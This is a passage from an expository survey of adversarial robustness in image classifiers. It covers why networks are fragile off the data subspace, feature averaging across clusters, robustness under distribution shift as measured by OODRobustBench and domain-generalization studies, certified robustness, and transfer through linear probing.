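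Gradient descent changes a weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, which all lie in P. The part of each weight vector perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the training data, but it can affect the output when an attacker moves an input outside P.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the training points be (10, 0) in class 1 and (−10, 0) in class −1. A network with two opposite neurons computes max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x), which equals w·x. Suppose w starts at (0.1, 0.8). Each training step adds a multiple of (10, 0) to it, so the second weight never changes. When the output at (10, 0) reaches 3, w is (0.3, 0.8). The boundary is then the slanted line 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0, which is only 3.5 from either training point. A vertical boundary would be 10 away. If the second weight had started at 0.08 instead, the distance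 would be 9.7.

In higher dimensions the leftovers of many neurons add up. Melamed and her co-authors proved that, with standard random starting weights, the gradient of N perpendicular to P at a point of P is very likely to have a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md)),

where k is the number of neurons active at that point. If half of the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are unused, this is 0.47. An output of 3 would then fall to zero after a move of at most about 6, provided the gradient stayed the same along the way. An input with 3,072 values of about 1 has a length of 55.

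A large gradient does not guarantee that the label changes, so they also proved that a small perturbation perpendicular to P does change it, and that the same direction works for every input up to its sign and length. This second theorem requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d).

The condition allows at most eight neurons for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their proof.

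Starting with smaller weights may therefore help, as may L2 regularization, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, including those that the training data don't affect. Shrinking by 0.1% per step for 2,300 steps would reduce the 0.8 in the example to 0.08.

Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, using a three-layer network. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the network more robust to perturbations off the subspace and to unrestricted ones, but barely changed its robustness to perturbations within the subspace. The projection made the digits fit the theory, whereas unaltered images only come close to lying in a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 directions contain 95% of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. The data still vary a little in the other directions, so training gets some signal there.

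### Margins follow the frequencies that carry information

Other experiments led to almost the opposite conclusion about unused directions. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how far images are from a network's decision boundary in chosen directions. This distance, called the margin, is the ℓ2 length of the smallest perturbation built only from those directions that changes the network's classification.

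The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. For a network with ten hidden layers, the median margin was 2.5 in the useful direction and 12.4 in the other 99 together. The network had learned a boundary that cut across the useful direction and depended little on the others.

For images, they used the discrete cosine transform, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies capture gradual shading and high frequencies fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even, which suggests that the network used information at every frequency, including detail that people ignore.

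Convolutional networks might favour low frequencies whatever the data, so the researchers tested whether the architecture explains these patterns. They swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the result. The swapped images look like noise to a person but contain the same information. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins swapped too, though not exactly. The small margins moved with the information, so the architecture alone cannot explain them. CIFAR-10 showed no clear change, as expected, since its margins were nearly even to begin with.

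In another test, the researchers kept only the 16 × 16 lowest frequencies of the 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these blurred images had large margins at the missing frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was 89.67%, about three points lower than usual. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the blurred ones correctly, because it depended on fine detail that the first network did not need.

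This conflicts with the theory of Melamed and her co-authors. The blurred images lie exactly in a subspace with a quarter of the input's dimensions, so leftover weights should make the network fragile at the missing frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found it unusually robust there. When they took a network trained on the original images and trained it for a few more epochs on the blurred ones, its margins at the missing frequencies grew, although under the theory those weights should not have changed.

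The difference in networks may explain this. The theorem covers two-layer networks trained without regularization, in which each neuron takes the whole image as input. Regularization would shrink unused weights during the extra epochs. In addition, convolutional networks apply filters to patches of a few pixels, which can vary in every direction even when whole images do not. Neither study tested these explanations. For convolutional networks on photographs, the evidence favours the view that boundaries lie close to the data in the directions where the data carry information.

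Adversarial training fits this picture, but on CIFAR-10 it oddly increased the margins most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations generated during training were almost entirely low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and his co-authors conclude that moving the training images slightly in some directions can make a network ignore quite different directions.

### Clusters that training merges into an average

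Neither account so far explains fragility on data where every pattern is robust, the labels are correct and the inputs vary in all directions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that classifiers trained on such data can still be fragile. Their data form k round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes, as each breed belongs to either cats or dogs. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other.

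A robust network for these data needs one neuron per cluster. The neuron for a cluster with centre μ computes max(0, 4μ·x/d − 2), which is 2 at the centre and 0 on the other clusters. Only one neuron responds to a typical input, and a perturbation must be longer than √d/8 to change the classification.

Gradient training does not find this network. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

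1. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that classify every training input with an output of at least 1.
2. Frei and his co-authors showed that every such point gives a network that classifies new inputs well, so the network does not overfit.
3. They also showed that each of these networks is sensitive to all k cluster directions at once, even though an input belongs to only one cluster.
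4. An attacker can therefore push slightly along every centre, away from the clusters of the true class and towards those of the other. If both classes have a fair share of the clusters, the total length needed is at most proportional to √(d/k).

With many clusters, this perturbation is far shorter than √d. The same perturbation, either added or subtracted, works on nearly every input and on every network that training might reach. When the clusters are tight enough, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is as accurate as the network and much harder to attack, so the network's fragility cannot be caused by poorly separated data or too few examples.

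### Why averaging is fragile, and a change that prevents it

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, give an explicit form for the fragile network. They scale the centres to length 1 and conjecture that, from small starting weights, ReLU neurons learn only the average direction of each class. The network then compares the input x with the sum of each class's centres.

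Suppose there are 100 perpendicular clusters, 50 in each class, and an input lies at the centre of a cluster in the first class. Its product with the sum of that class's centres is 1, and its product with the sum of the other class's centres is 0. Moving the input 0.01 away from each centre of its own class and 0.01 towards each centre of the other changes each product by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so both become 0.5 and the classes tie. This perturbation has length √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, although the nearest centre of the other class is 1.41 away. In general, with K clusters, a perturbation of length 1/√K is enough to tie the classes.

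Using a separate neuron for each cluster does not solve this alone, because fifty weak responses of 0.01 still add up to 0.5. The robust network of Frei and colleagues subtracts 2 inside each neuron, which sets weak responses to zero. Min and Vidal instead raise each response to a power p. With p = 3, the strong response in the example falls only to 0.97, while the fifty weak ones add up to 0.00005. An attacker must then move the input about halfway to a centre of the other class, a distance of 0.71.

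The power also affects which solution training reaches. While the network's weights are still small, each neuron mainly turns towards a weighted sum of the inputs of its class that activate it. With ReLU, the inputs are weighted equally, so the neuron turns towards the average of these inputs. With power p, each input's weight in the sum is proportional to cos^(p−1) of its angle to the neuron.

Suppose a neuron points between two centres, with a cosine of 0.8 to one and 0.6 to the other. With ReLU, the two centres pull equally, so the neuron turns towards the middle. With p = 2, they pull in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so the neuron's direction doesn't change. With p = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre. This is why the conjecture about learning individual clusters starts at p = 3. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks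 closely matched both predictions.

Later work proved much of what had been conjectured. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent from small starting weights leads ReLU neurons to averages of the cluster centres when the centres are perpendicular. Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that a network with the polynomial activation, trained without adversarial examples, reaches the greatest robustness possible on such data. Pal and colleagues had shown when robust classifiers exist for localized data but not how to train one, and Min and Vidal present their result as that missing step.

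Li and colleagues found another solution, which keeps ReLU but changes the labels. If the network is trained to predict individual clusters and these are then merged into classes, the resulting classifier is again as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. For example, training on breeds could give a more robust classifier of cats and dogs than training on the labels "cat" and "dog". A third option is to change the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives conditions under which gradient flow on an adversarial loss leads one layer of a simplified transformer to the most robust solution for Gaussian mixtures.

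### How far real images meet the assumptions

The theorems ask for much tidier data than photographs. In the work of Frei and colleagues, the number of clusters, their spread σ and the overlap between their centres must satisfy

k · (largest |μᵢ·μⱼ| + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10.

For d = 3,072 and ten exactly perpendicular cluster centres, σ must be below about 0.017, while the coordinates of the centres are around 1 in size. With 100 clusters, the limit falls to 0.0012. Averaging is most harmful when there are many clusters, which is also when the condition is hardest to meet. Pictures of cats vary far more than this condition allows. The theorems also cover only two-layer networks.

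The effect may still occur where the proofs do not apply. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to distinguish even MNIST digits from odd ones, a task in which each digit forms a natural cluster. After they subtracted the average image, pictures of the same digit usually had a clear positive correlation, while pictures of different digits had a small or negative one. Networks with a higher power p were more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory's explanation does not directly apply. The gain also appeared when the networks classified all ten digits, a task without the hidden clusters that the theory requires.

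Their other test used Caltech256, a collection of object photographs in 256 categories, which they sorted into ten arbitrary groups. The networks received features from a large network already trained on ImageNet, because these form clearer clusters than raw pixels. Higher powers again improved accuracy and robustness.

Li and his co-authors report signs of averaging on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that networks trained with finer labels were more robust. They also suggest that a deep network may combine many small, meaningful and fairly robust features into one fragile feature. If so, some of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs would be products of training, and finer labels or a different activation function could remove them without losing information.

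## Robustness when test inputs come from a different source

The experiments so far mostly used test images from the same source as the training images. A deployed classifier will receive photographs that other people took, with other cameras and in other weather. Its robust accuracy could then fall because it may misclassify more images before any attack, and because the images it still classifies correctly may lie closer to its decision boundary, where a smaller perturbation is enough to change the prediction.

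### 706 networks and 23 shifts

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects in 706 networks. Of these, 396 were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The other 15 used methods for resisting image corruptions or other kinds of attack. The researchers took 187 networks from RobustBench and other publications and trained the rest, using 20 architectures and four training methods.

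The test images show the same classes as the training images but come from different distributions:

- For CIFAR-10 there are four natural shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets that resemble the original, CINIC draws on ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR-10-R contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons.
- ImageNet also has four. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set, ImageNet-R contains renditions, ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an ordinary network got wrong.
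- Both datasets have 15 corruptions, each at five strengths. They include noise, blur, fog, snow, low contrast and JPEG compression.

The attacker perturbs the shifted image, using the same norm and budget as in training. A network's overall score is the mean of its average over the four natural shifts and its average over the 15 corruptions. CIFAR-10-R, a natural shift, therefore makes up an eighth of the score, and fog, a corruption, only a thirtieth.

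AutoAttack would have been too slow for about 60,000 evaluations, so Li and his co-authors used MM5, which is about 32 times as fast. On the original test images, MM5's estimates of robust accuracy were on average 0.16 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. On corrupted images, the two attacks' estimates differed by at most 0.4 points for the ten networks checked, which is small compared with the effects of the shifts.

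The benchmark also includes six attacks that the networks were not trained on, such as attacks with larger perturbation limits or changes of colour. This is a separate kind of shift because the attack changes while the images stay the same.

### Which shifts do the most damage

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ training, 20 points for those with ℓ2 training and 27 points for the ImageNet networks. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks had their largest falls on CIFAR-10-R (38 points), low contrast (32) and fog (30).

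Fog and low contrast bring pixel values closer together while the attacker's budget stays the same, which helps the attacker, as fading the images did in the earlier example. So part of the loss of robustness would probably remain even in a network trained on foggy pictures. The benchmark does not measure how large that part is, because its networks were not trained on the shifted images.

Noise usually did much less harm, but one network's performance collapsed. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained that network in 2022 with a method designed to avoid unnecessarily wide margins.

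| | Average fall | Fall for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 9 points | 46 points |
| Impulse noise | 12 points | 43 points |
| Shot noise | 8 points | 38 points |

Its robust accuracy was 61.0% on the original test images, so only about 15% of that remained under Gaussian noise. In the overall ranking, which includes the unfamiliar attacks, it dropped from 22nd to 57th. The method doesn't always have this effect, since a network trained with it for ℓ2 attacks ranked tenth on the original images and ninth under shift. Networks trained with some kinds of data augmentation, such as AutoAugment, had a milder version of the same problem. Li and colleagues don't explain the collapse. It didn't show up in ordinary tests of robust accuracy, which is a good reason to test under shift as well.

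### Why robust accuracy falls further than clean accuracy

The table shows the most robust network in each setting. The last column gives the proportion of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy).

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share that withstand attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, original images | 93.3% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
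| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, shifted images | 76.0% | 44.5% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, original images | 95.5% | 85.0% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, shifted images | 80.0% | 60.8% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet, original images | 78.9% | 59.8% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, shifted images | 45.8% | 23.6% | 51.5% |

For the best ℓ∞ network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 17 points and robust accuracy by 26. Originally, 75.9% of correctly classified images withstood attack. If that share had stayed the same, robust accuracy would have fallen only to 57.7%. So about half of the loss in robust accuracy comes from the network misclassifying more images without an attack, and the other half from fewer of the correctly classified images withstanding one.

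The extra loss might suggest that adversarial training fails in some special way on unfamiliar images. But a simple model predicts most of it. Suppose that the distances of images from the decision boundary follow a normal distribution, with negative values for misclassified images, and that an attack moves every image the same distance towards the wrong side. Then:

1. A clean accuracy of 93.3% means that the average image is 1.49 standard deviations on the right side of the boundary.
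2. A robust accuracy of 70.8% means that the attack reduces this to 0.55, so it moves images by 0.95.
3. A clean accuracy of 76.0% under shift means that the average image is now only 0.71 on the right side.
4. The same attack takes it to 0.24 on the wrong side, which gives a robust accuracy of 40.5%.

The measured figure was 44.5%, slightly better than predicted. The same calculation predicts 57.1% for the ℓ2 network, which reached 60.8%, and 25.5% for the ImageNet network, which reached 23.6%. The model is crude, since it reduces many classes to one boundary and many shifts to one average. It still shows that moving images closer to the boundary can reduce robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, even when the attack is no stronger.

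Li and his co-authors also report that networks with higher robust accuracy on the original images lose more of it under shift. This is true in percentage points. In their main comparison of published CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ training, the most robust network lost 26 points, while the least robust lost 18, falling from 43.3% to 25.4%. But the most robust network kept a larger share of its original robust accuracy, 63% compared with 59%.

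### A nearly straight line

Robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy under most shifts very well. For the ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues fitted these lines, with all values in per cent:

natural shifts: robust accuracy = 0.64 × original robust accuracy − 6.30

corruptions: robust accuracy = 0.79 × original robust accuracy − 4.16

The lines account for 99% and 98% of the variation between networks. For the best network, which scores 70.76% on the original images, they predict 39.0% on natural shifts and 51.7% on corruptions. The mean of these predictions is 45.4%, and the measured value was 44.5%. For a network at the current record of 75.28%, the predicted mean would be 48.6%.

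The slopes show how much of an improvement carries over. A gain of ten points on the original test images comes with a gain of about 6.4 points on natural shifts and 7.9 on corruptions. These are averages of very different lines, though:

| Test images | Slope | Intercept | Prediction for the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness changes | 0.98 | −2.69 | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.88 | −9.13 | 53.1% |
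| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 4.41 | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82 | −8.59 | 49.4% |
| CINIC | 0.61 | −2.90 | 40.3% |
| Low contrast | 0.39 | −5.12 | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10-R | 0.25 | −4.60 | 13.1% |

Predicted robust accuracy is more than 20 points lower on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original test set, even though CIFAR-10.1 was built to imitate that set. On CIFAR-10-R, a 10-point gain on the original images brings a gain of only 2.5 points.

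The evidence for this relation is stronger than in earlier work. According to the OODRobustBench website, RobustBench had found a similar trend using 39 networks of two related architectures and three shifts. The relation doesn't automatically follow from a similar one for clean accuracy, because clean and robust accuracy often move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on the original images didn't appear to help predict robust accuracy under shift, so someone choosing between networks for a new environment has to test them under attack first.

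Part of the close fit comes from the choice of networks. Many of the networks that Li and his co-authors trained were weak, which widened the range of quality and made the trend easier to see. When they kept only the published networks with ℓ2 training, the line for Gaussian noise accounted for 45% of the variation instead of 94%, but the line for all the dataset shifts together still accounted for 99%. The overall trend is therefore reliable, but it doesn't reliably predict which of several good networks will do best under noise. The collapse of the network by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli is an extreme example.

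### How far the line can be extended

Li and colleagues extended the lines to the point where a network has perfect robust accuracy on the original images. On CIFAR-10, such a network would reach 57.7% on natural shifts and 74.8% on corruptions, or 66% overall. The overall ceiling is 71% for the ℓ2 networks and 43% for the ImageNet networks.

The ImageNet ceiling is low because gains in robust accuracy on the original test images barely carry over to several of the shifted test sets. Each percentage point gained on the original images predicts a gain of 0.30 points on ObjectNet, 0.12 in fog and 0.023 on ImageNet-A. If these linear trends held, a network with 100% robust accuracy on the original images would have 24% on ObjectNet, 8% in fog and under 2% on ImageNet-A. It would reach 78% on ImageNet-V2, where the predicted gain is 0.82 points.

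These ceilings are what current methods would achieve if the trends continued. Unlike the lowest achievable robust error, they are not set by the images, and a new method could have a different slope. Perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may also be unattainable. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a plateau of about 90%, where the trend lines give 59% robust accuracy under shift.

The ceilings also depend on fitting straight lines to percentages. Miller and others, who studied the same kind of relation for clean accuracy in 2021, first transformed the data nonlinearly. One such transformation replaces each accuracy with its normal quantile, Φ⁻¹, as in the four-step calculation above. On that scale, 100% accuracy is at infinity, so any rising line approaches 100% under shift as accuracy without shift approaches 100%. The table compares the published lines with a line on the quantile scale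 through two CIFAR-10 networks, the best one and the one at 43.3%.

| Robust accuracy, original images | Prediction under shift, percentages | Prediction under shift, quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 43.3% | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| 70.8% | 45.4% | 44.5% |
| 90% | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 99% | 65.6% | 87.9% |

Between the two networks, the predictions differ by less than two points, but at 99% they differ by 22 points. The fitted lines are useful for predicting modest improvements over existing networks. The figures of 66% and 43% are much less certain, because they depend on conditions that no existing network comes close to meeting.

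### Attempts to beat the line

To find methods that do better than the trend, Li and his co-authors subtracted the line's prediction from each network's robust accuracy under shift. They call the difference effective robustness. A network can have high robust accuracy under shift but zero effective robustness, if its score on the original images predicts that accuracy exactly.

This is largely what happened with additional training images. The table applies the two CIFAR-10 lines to networks trained with different data.

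| Training images | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, shifted images | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (Rice and others, 2020) | 53.5% | 32.1% | 33.0% |
| 500,000 more real images (Carmon and colleagues) | 59.8% | 36.7% | 37.5% |
| Generated images (Gowal and colleagues) | 66.2% | 42.8% | 42.1% |
| Images from a better generator (Wang and others, 2023) | 70.8% | 44.5% | 45.4% |

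All four networks are within a point of the prediction, even though they differ in both architecture and training data. More images raised robustness under shift by about 12 points from the first row to the last. That is about what one would expect from the improvement on the original images, so the extra images, real or generated, gave no special protection against the shift.

The revised version of the study concludes that most techniques give little or no effective robustness. None of the augmentations, architectures, network sizes or training methods with reported figures rose more than about 1.5 points above the line for dataset shifts. The first draft was more favourable to extra data and data augmentation.

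The differences are small. On ImageNet, for example, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, was 1.5 points above the line and a large ResNet was 1.3 points below it. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a stronger data augmentation called IDBH raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points on the original images but by only 1.4 points under shift, so the network ended up further below the line.

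A network trained with variation regularization, a method that Dai and others designed against unfamiliar attacks, had lower robust accuracy on the original images than a network with standard adversarial training (49.9% compared with 52.4%). Under distribution shift, its robust accuracy was slightly higher (31.8% compared with 31.6%). The networks also differed in other ways, so this small advantage may not come from the method.

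Resisting unfamiliar attacks and resisting unfamiliar images seem to be different problems. The hypersphere embedding method scored 16 points above the trend for unfamiliar attacks but 0.7 points below the trend for dataset shifts. The conference version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), argues that high robust accuracy under shift will require new methods.

### Training on several domains

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached the more encouraging conclusion that robustness generalizes to unseen domains. A domain is a set of images from one source or in one style. The PACS collection, for example, shows the same seven classes in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained networks on all domains but one and tested them on the one left out.

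They adversarially trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, weighting clean and perturbed images equally. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on four datasets of everyday and wildlife images and one of medical images. The medical task was to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training images. The last column shows the robust accuracy in the unseen domain, predicted from the loss of clean accuracy using the earlier four-step calculation.

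| | Clean, training domains | Robust, training domains | Clean, unseen domain | Robust, unseen domain | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 47% |
| OfficeHome | 72.0% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% | 32% |
| VLCS | 79.7% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 47.1% | 46% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 4.0% | 14% |
| Tumour detection | 95.3% | 83.3% | 91.4% | 61.0% | 74% |

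Networks with ordinary training had less than 1% robust accuracy in every unseen domain. By comparison, most of the adversarially trained networks kept much of their robustness. TRADES, a training method that also penalises differences between a network's outputs for clean and perturbed versions of an image, had higher robust accuracy in both training and unseen domains. This agrees with the upward trend that Li and colleagues found, although two methods are too few to show whether the relation is linear.

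The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Robust accuracy fell by 19 points on PACS, 18 on OfficeHome and 12 on VLCS, similar to the average fall of 18 points on CIFAR-10. The conclusions differ because Alhamoud and colleagues compare the result with the near-zero robustness of ordinary networks and emphasise how much robustness remains, while Li and colleagues compare it with the same network's robustness on familiar images and emphasise the loss. Deciding whether to use adversarial training requires the first comparison, and estimating how a robust network will perform in a new place requires the second.

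Both studies also include shifts that remove most of the robustness. On TerraIncognita, a dataset of wild animal photographs taken by automatic cameras at different locations, robust accuracy fell from 53% to 4%. Each camera photographs many animals against the same background, so a network may learn features that do not apply at a new location. Whether robustness appears to generalize therefore depends on which datasets are included in the average.

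Three differences between the experiments could have made the task easier for Alhamoud and his co-authors. Their budget was a quarter of the one for CIFAR-10, their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and training on several domains may make a network insensitive to differences in style. They did not vary the number of training domains, so the results do not show whether training on several domains helped.

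### A new hospital

The tumour results are less reassuring than the 61.0% makes them look. At the new hospital, clean accuracy fell by only four points, but robust accuracy fell by 22. From the drop in clean accuracy alone, one would expect robust accuracy of about 74%. Images from the new hospital were therefore more vulnerable than expected, and a hospital that tested only clean accuracy would have seen little sign of it.

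The task also has only two answers, so a program that always gives the same one has a robust accuracy of 50% if tumours appear in half of the images. The adversarially trained network was only 11 points better, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across training runs. TRADES did somewhat better, with a robust accuracy of 67.6% at the new hospital.

### Certificates on unfamiliar images

Alhamoud and his co-authors also tested certified robustness. They used randomized smoothing, which turns any network into a classifier with provable ℓ2 robustness:

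1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one.
2. Run the network on all the copies and give the most common answer.
3. Estimate a lower limit, p, on the probability of that answer.
4. Certify that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change it.

The proof behind randomized smoothing holds for any image, whatever distribution it comes from. A distribution shift therefore cannot invalidate a certificate, but it can shrink the certified radius or cause a wrong answer to be certified. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, a network that classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly has a certified radius of 0.58. If the share falls to 90% on an unfamiliar image, the prediction is still correct but the radius shrinks to 0.32.

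On PACS, the average certified radius of a ResNet-50 was only about 6% smaller in the unseen domain. According to the paper, this average covers only correctly classified images, so it probably understates the total loss by leaving out images that the network now gets wrong. Results were similar for certificates against rotation, translation and scaling. A vision transformer had larger certified radii than the ResNet in unseen domains.

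Certified accuracy fell four times as much at the unseen hospital as on PACS, even though tissue images from another hospital look more like the training images than a sketch looks like a photograph. The size of the visible difference therefore poorly predicted the drop in certified accuracy. Li and colleagues mention that Sun and others (2022) also studied certified robustness under shift, testing a few leading methods on corrupted images.

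### Why image similarity is a poor predictor

To test whether robustness carries over better to more similar images, Alhamoud and his co-authors left each PACS domain out of training in turn. They compared its FID from the training domains, which is lower for more similar collections of images, with the change in certified radius. Photographs were the least similar to the other domains, with an FID of 34.3, yet robustness carried over to them best. For translation, the average certified radius was 0.1 larger on the photographs than on the training domains.

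This does not contradict the bound of Sehwag and colleagues for substitute training distributions, which allows but does not require a large loss of robustness when two distributions are far apart. The bound also uses a different distance from FID, which was a poor way to rank image generators in their experiments.

Photographs may also do well because they are easier to classify than sketches. If the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, as in the other experiments, they had also seen more than a million photographs before the test, which FID between the PACS domains does not take into account. The experiment shows that FID alone can be badly misleading, but with only four domains and a different training set for each, it is too small to rule out a relation between similarity and robustness.

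### Carrying robustness to a new task

In all these tests, the classes stayed the same, but developers often adapt a network trained on one task to another with different classes. The simplest way is linear probing, which keeps the network's internal representation of images and trains only a new final layer. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, studied how much robustness this preserves.

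Let g(x) be the representation of an image, a list of numbers, and let the score for class j be f(x)ⱼ = Wⱼ · g(x), where Wⱼ is the list of weights for that class. If the network predicts class y, a perturbation δ cannot change the prediction as long as

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of |f(x)ᵧ − f(x)ⱼ| / ‖Wᵧ − Wⱼ‖.

The left side is how far the attacker can move the representation, and the right side is the representation's distance from the nearest class boundary. If two classes have scores of 5 and 2, and their weights differ by a vector of length 1.5, the representation must move by at least 3/1.5 = 2 to make the scores equal. If no permitted perturbation moves it by more than 1.8, the prediction is safe.

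Nern and colleagues also proved a bound for the whole dataset. Let S be the average, over all images, of the furthest distance the attacker can move the representation. For cross-entropy loss,

average rise in loss under attack ≤ 2 · (length of the longest Wⱼ) · S.

S depends on the representation and the new images but not on their labels, so a developer can estimate it before training the new layer.

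The researchers started with two adversarially trained networks, one trained on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the other on ImageNet. They adapted both to CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, a collection of photographs of buildings and landscapes.

| Original training data | New task | S | Rise in loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
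| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.4 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 |

The ImageNet network was very robust on Intel Image and not robust at all on the other two tasks. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a rise of 4.14 or 9.4 means the attack made the network confidently wrong. Robustness depended strongly on the input images, since the attacker could move the same representation 19 times as far on Fashion-MNIST as on Intel Image. Nern and her co-authors suggest that the cause is the large difference between ImageNet photographs and the low-resolution images in the other two datasets.

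The bound held in every case but was very loose. For the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, the longest Wⱼ was 4.4, so the bound allowed the loss to rise by up to 8.6, while the actual rise was 0.74. Across the six cases, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the actual rise. It is therefore better for comparing tasks than for predicting a particular loss. Comparing S between different networks is risky, because doubling every number in a representation and halving the weights changes S but not the classifier.

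The bound suggests keeping the new weights small as a precaution. Penalising large weights for the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 reduced the length of the longest Wⱼ from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. The penalty barely helped the ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, where the loss still rose by 3.57, because it affects only the last layer and the attacker could still move the representation just as far.

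## What adversarial training does to accuracy under natural shifts

OODRobustBench attacked the shifted images, but many classifiers in use will encounter shifts without an attacker, such as fog on the road or a familiar object in an unfamiliar room. In those cases, clean accuracy on the shifted images is what matters. Adversarial training tends to raise this accuracy under noise and lower it under fog. Some kinds of adversarial training also make networks depend more on backgrounds.

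### Errors in noise and nearby errors

The case for a benefit comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Suppose that a classifier has a flat boundary at an ℓ2 distance d from an image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels there are. If a share μ of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, then

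d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. Random noise with this σ has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 in a CIFAR-10 image. So a classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies can still be fooled by an adversarial change about 24 times shorter than the noise.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and his co-authors measured both quantities on test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula for a flat boundary. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise, and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

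If a network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy images, with μ below one half, a theorem based on concentration of measure guarantees that at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. The tested networks were already close to this limit, so making them more robust on noisy images requires reducing their error rate in noise. The theorem doesn't apply to the clean image at the centre, where the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error has only been observed.

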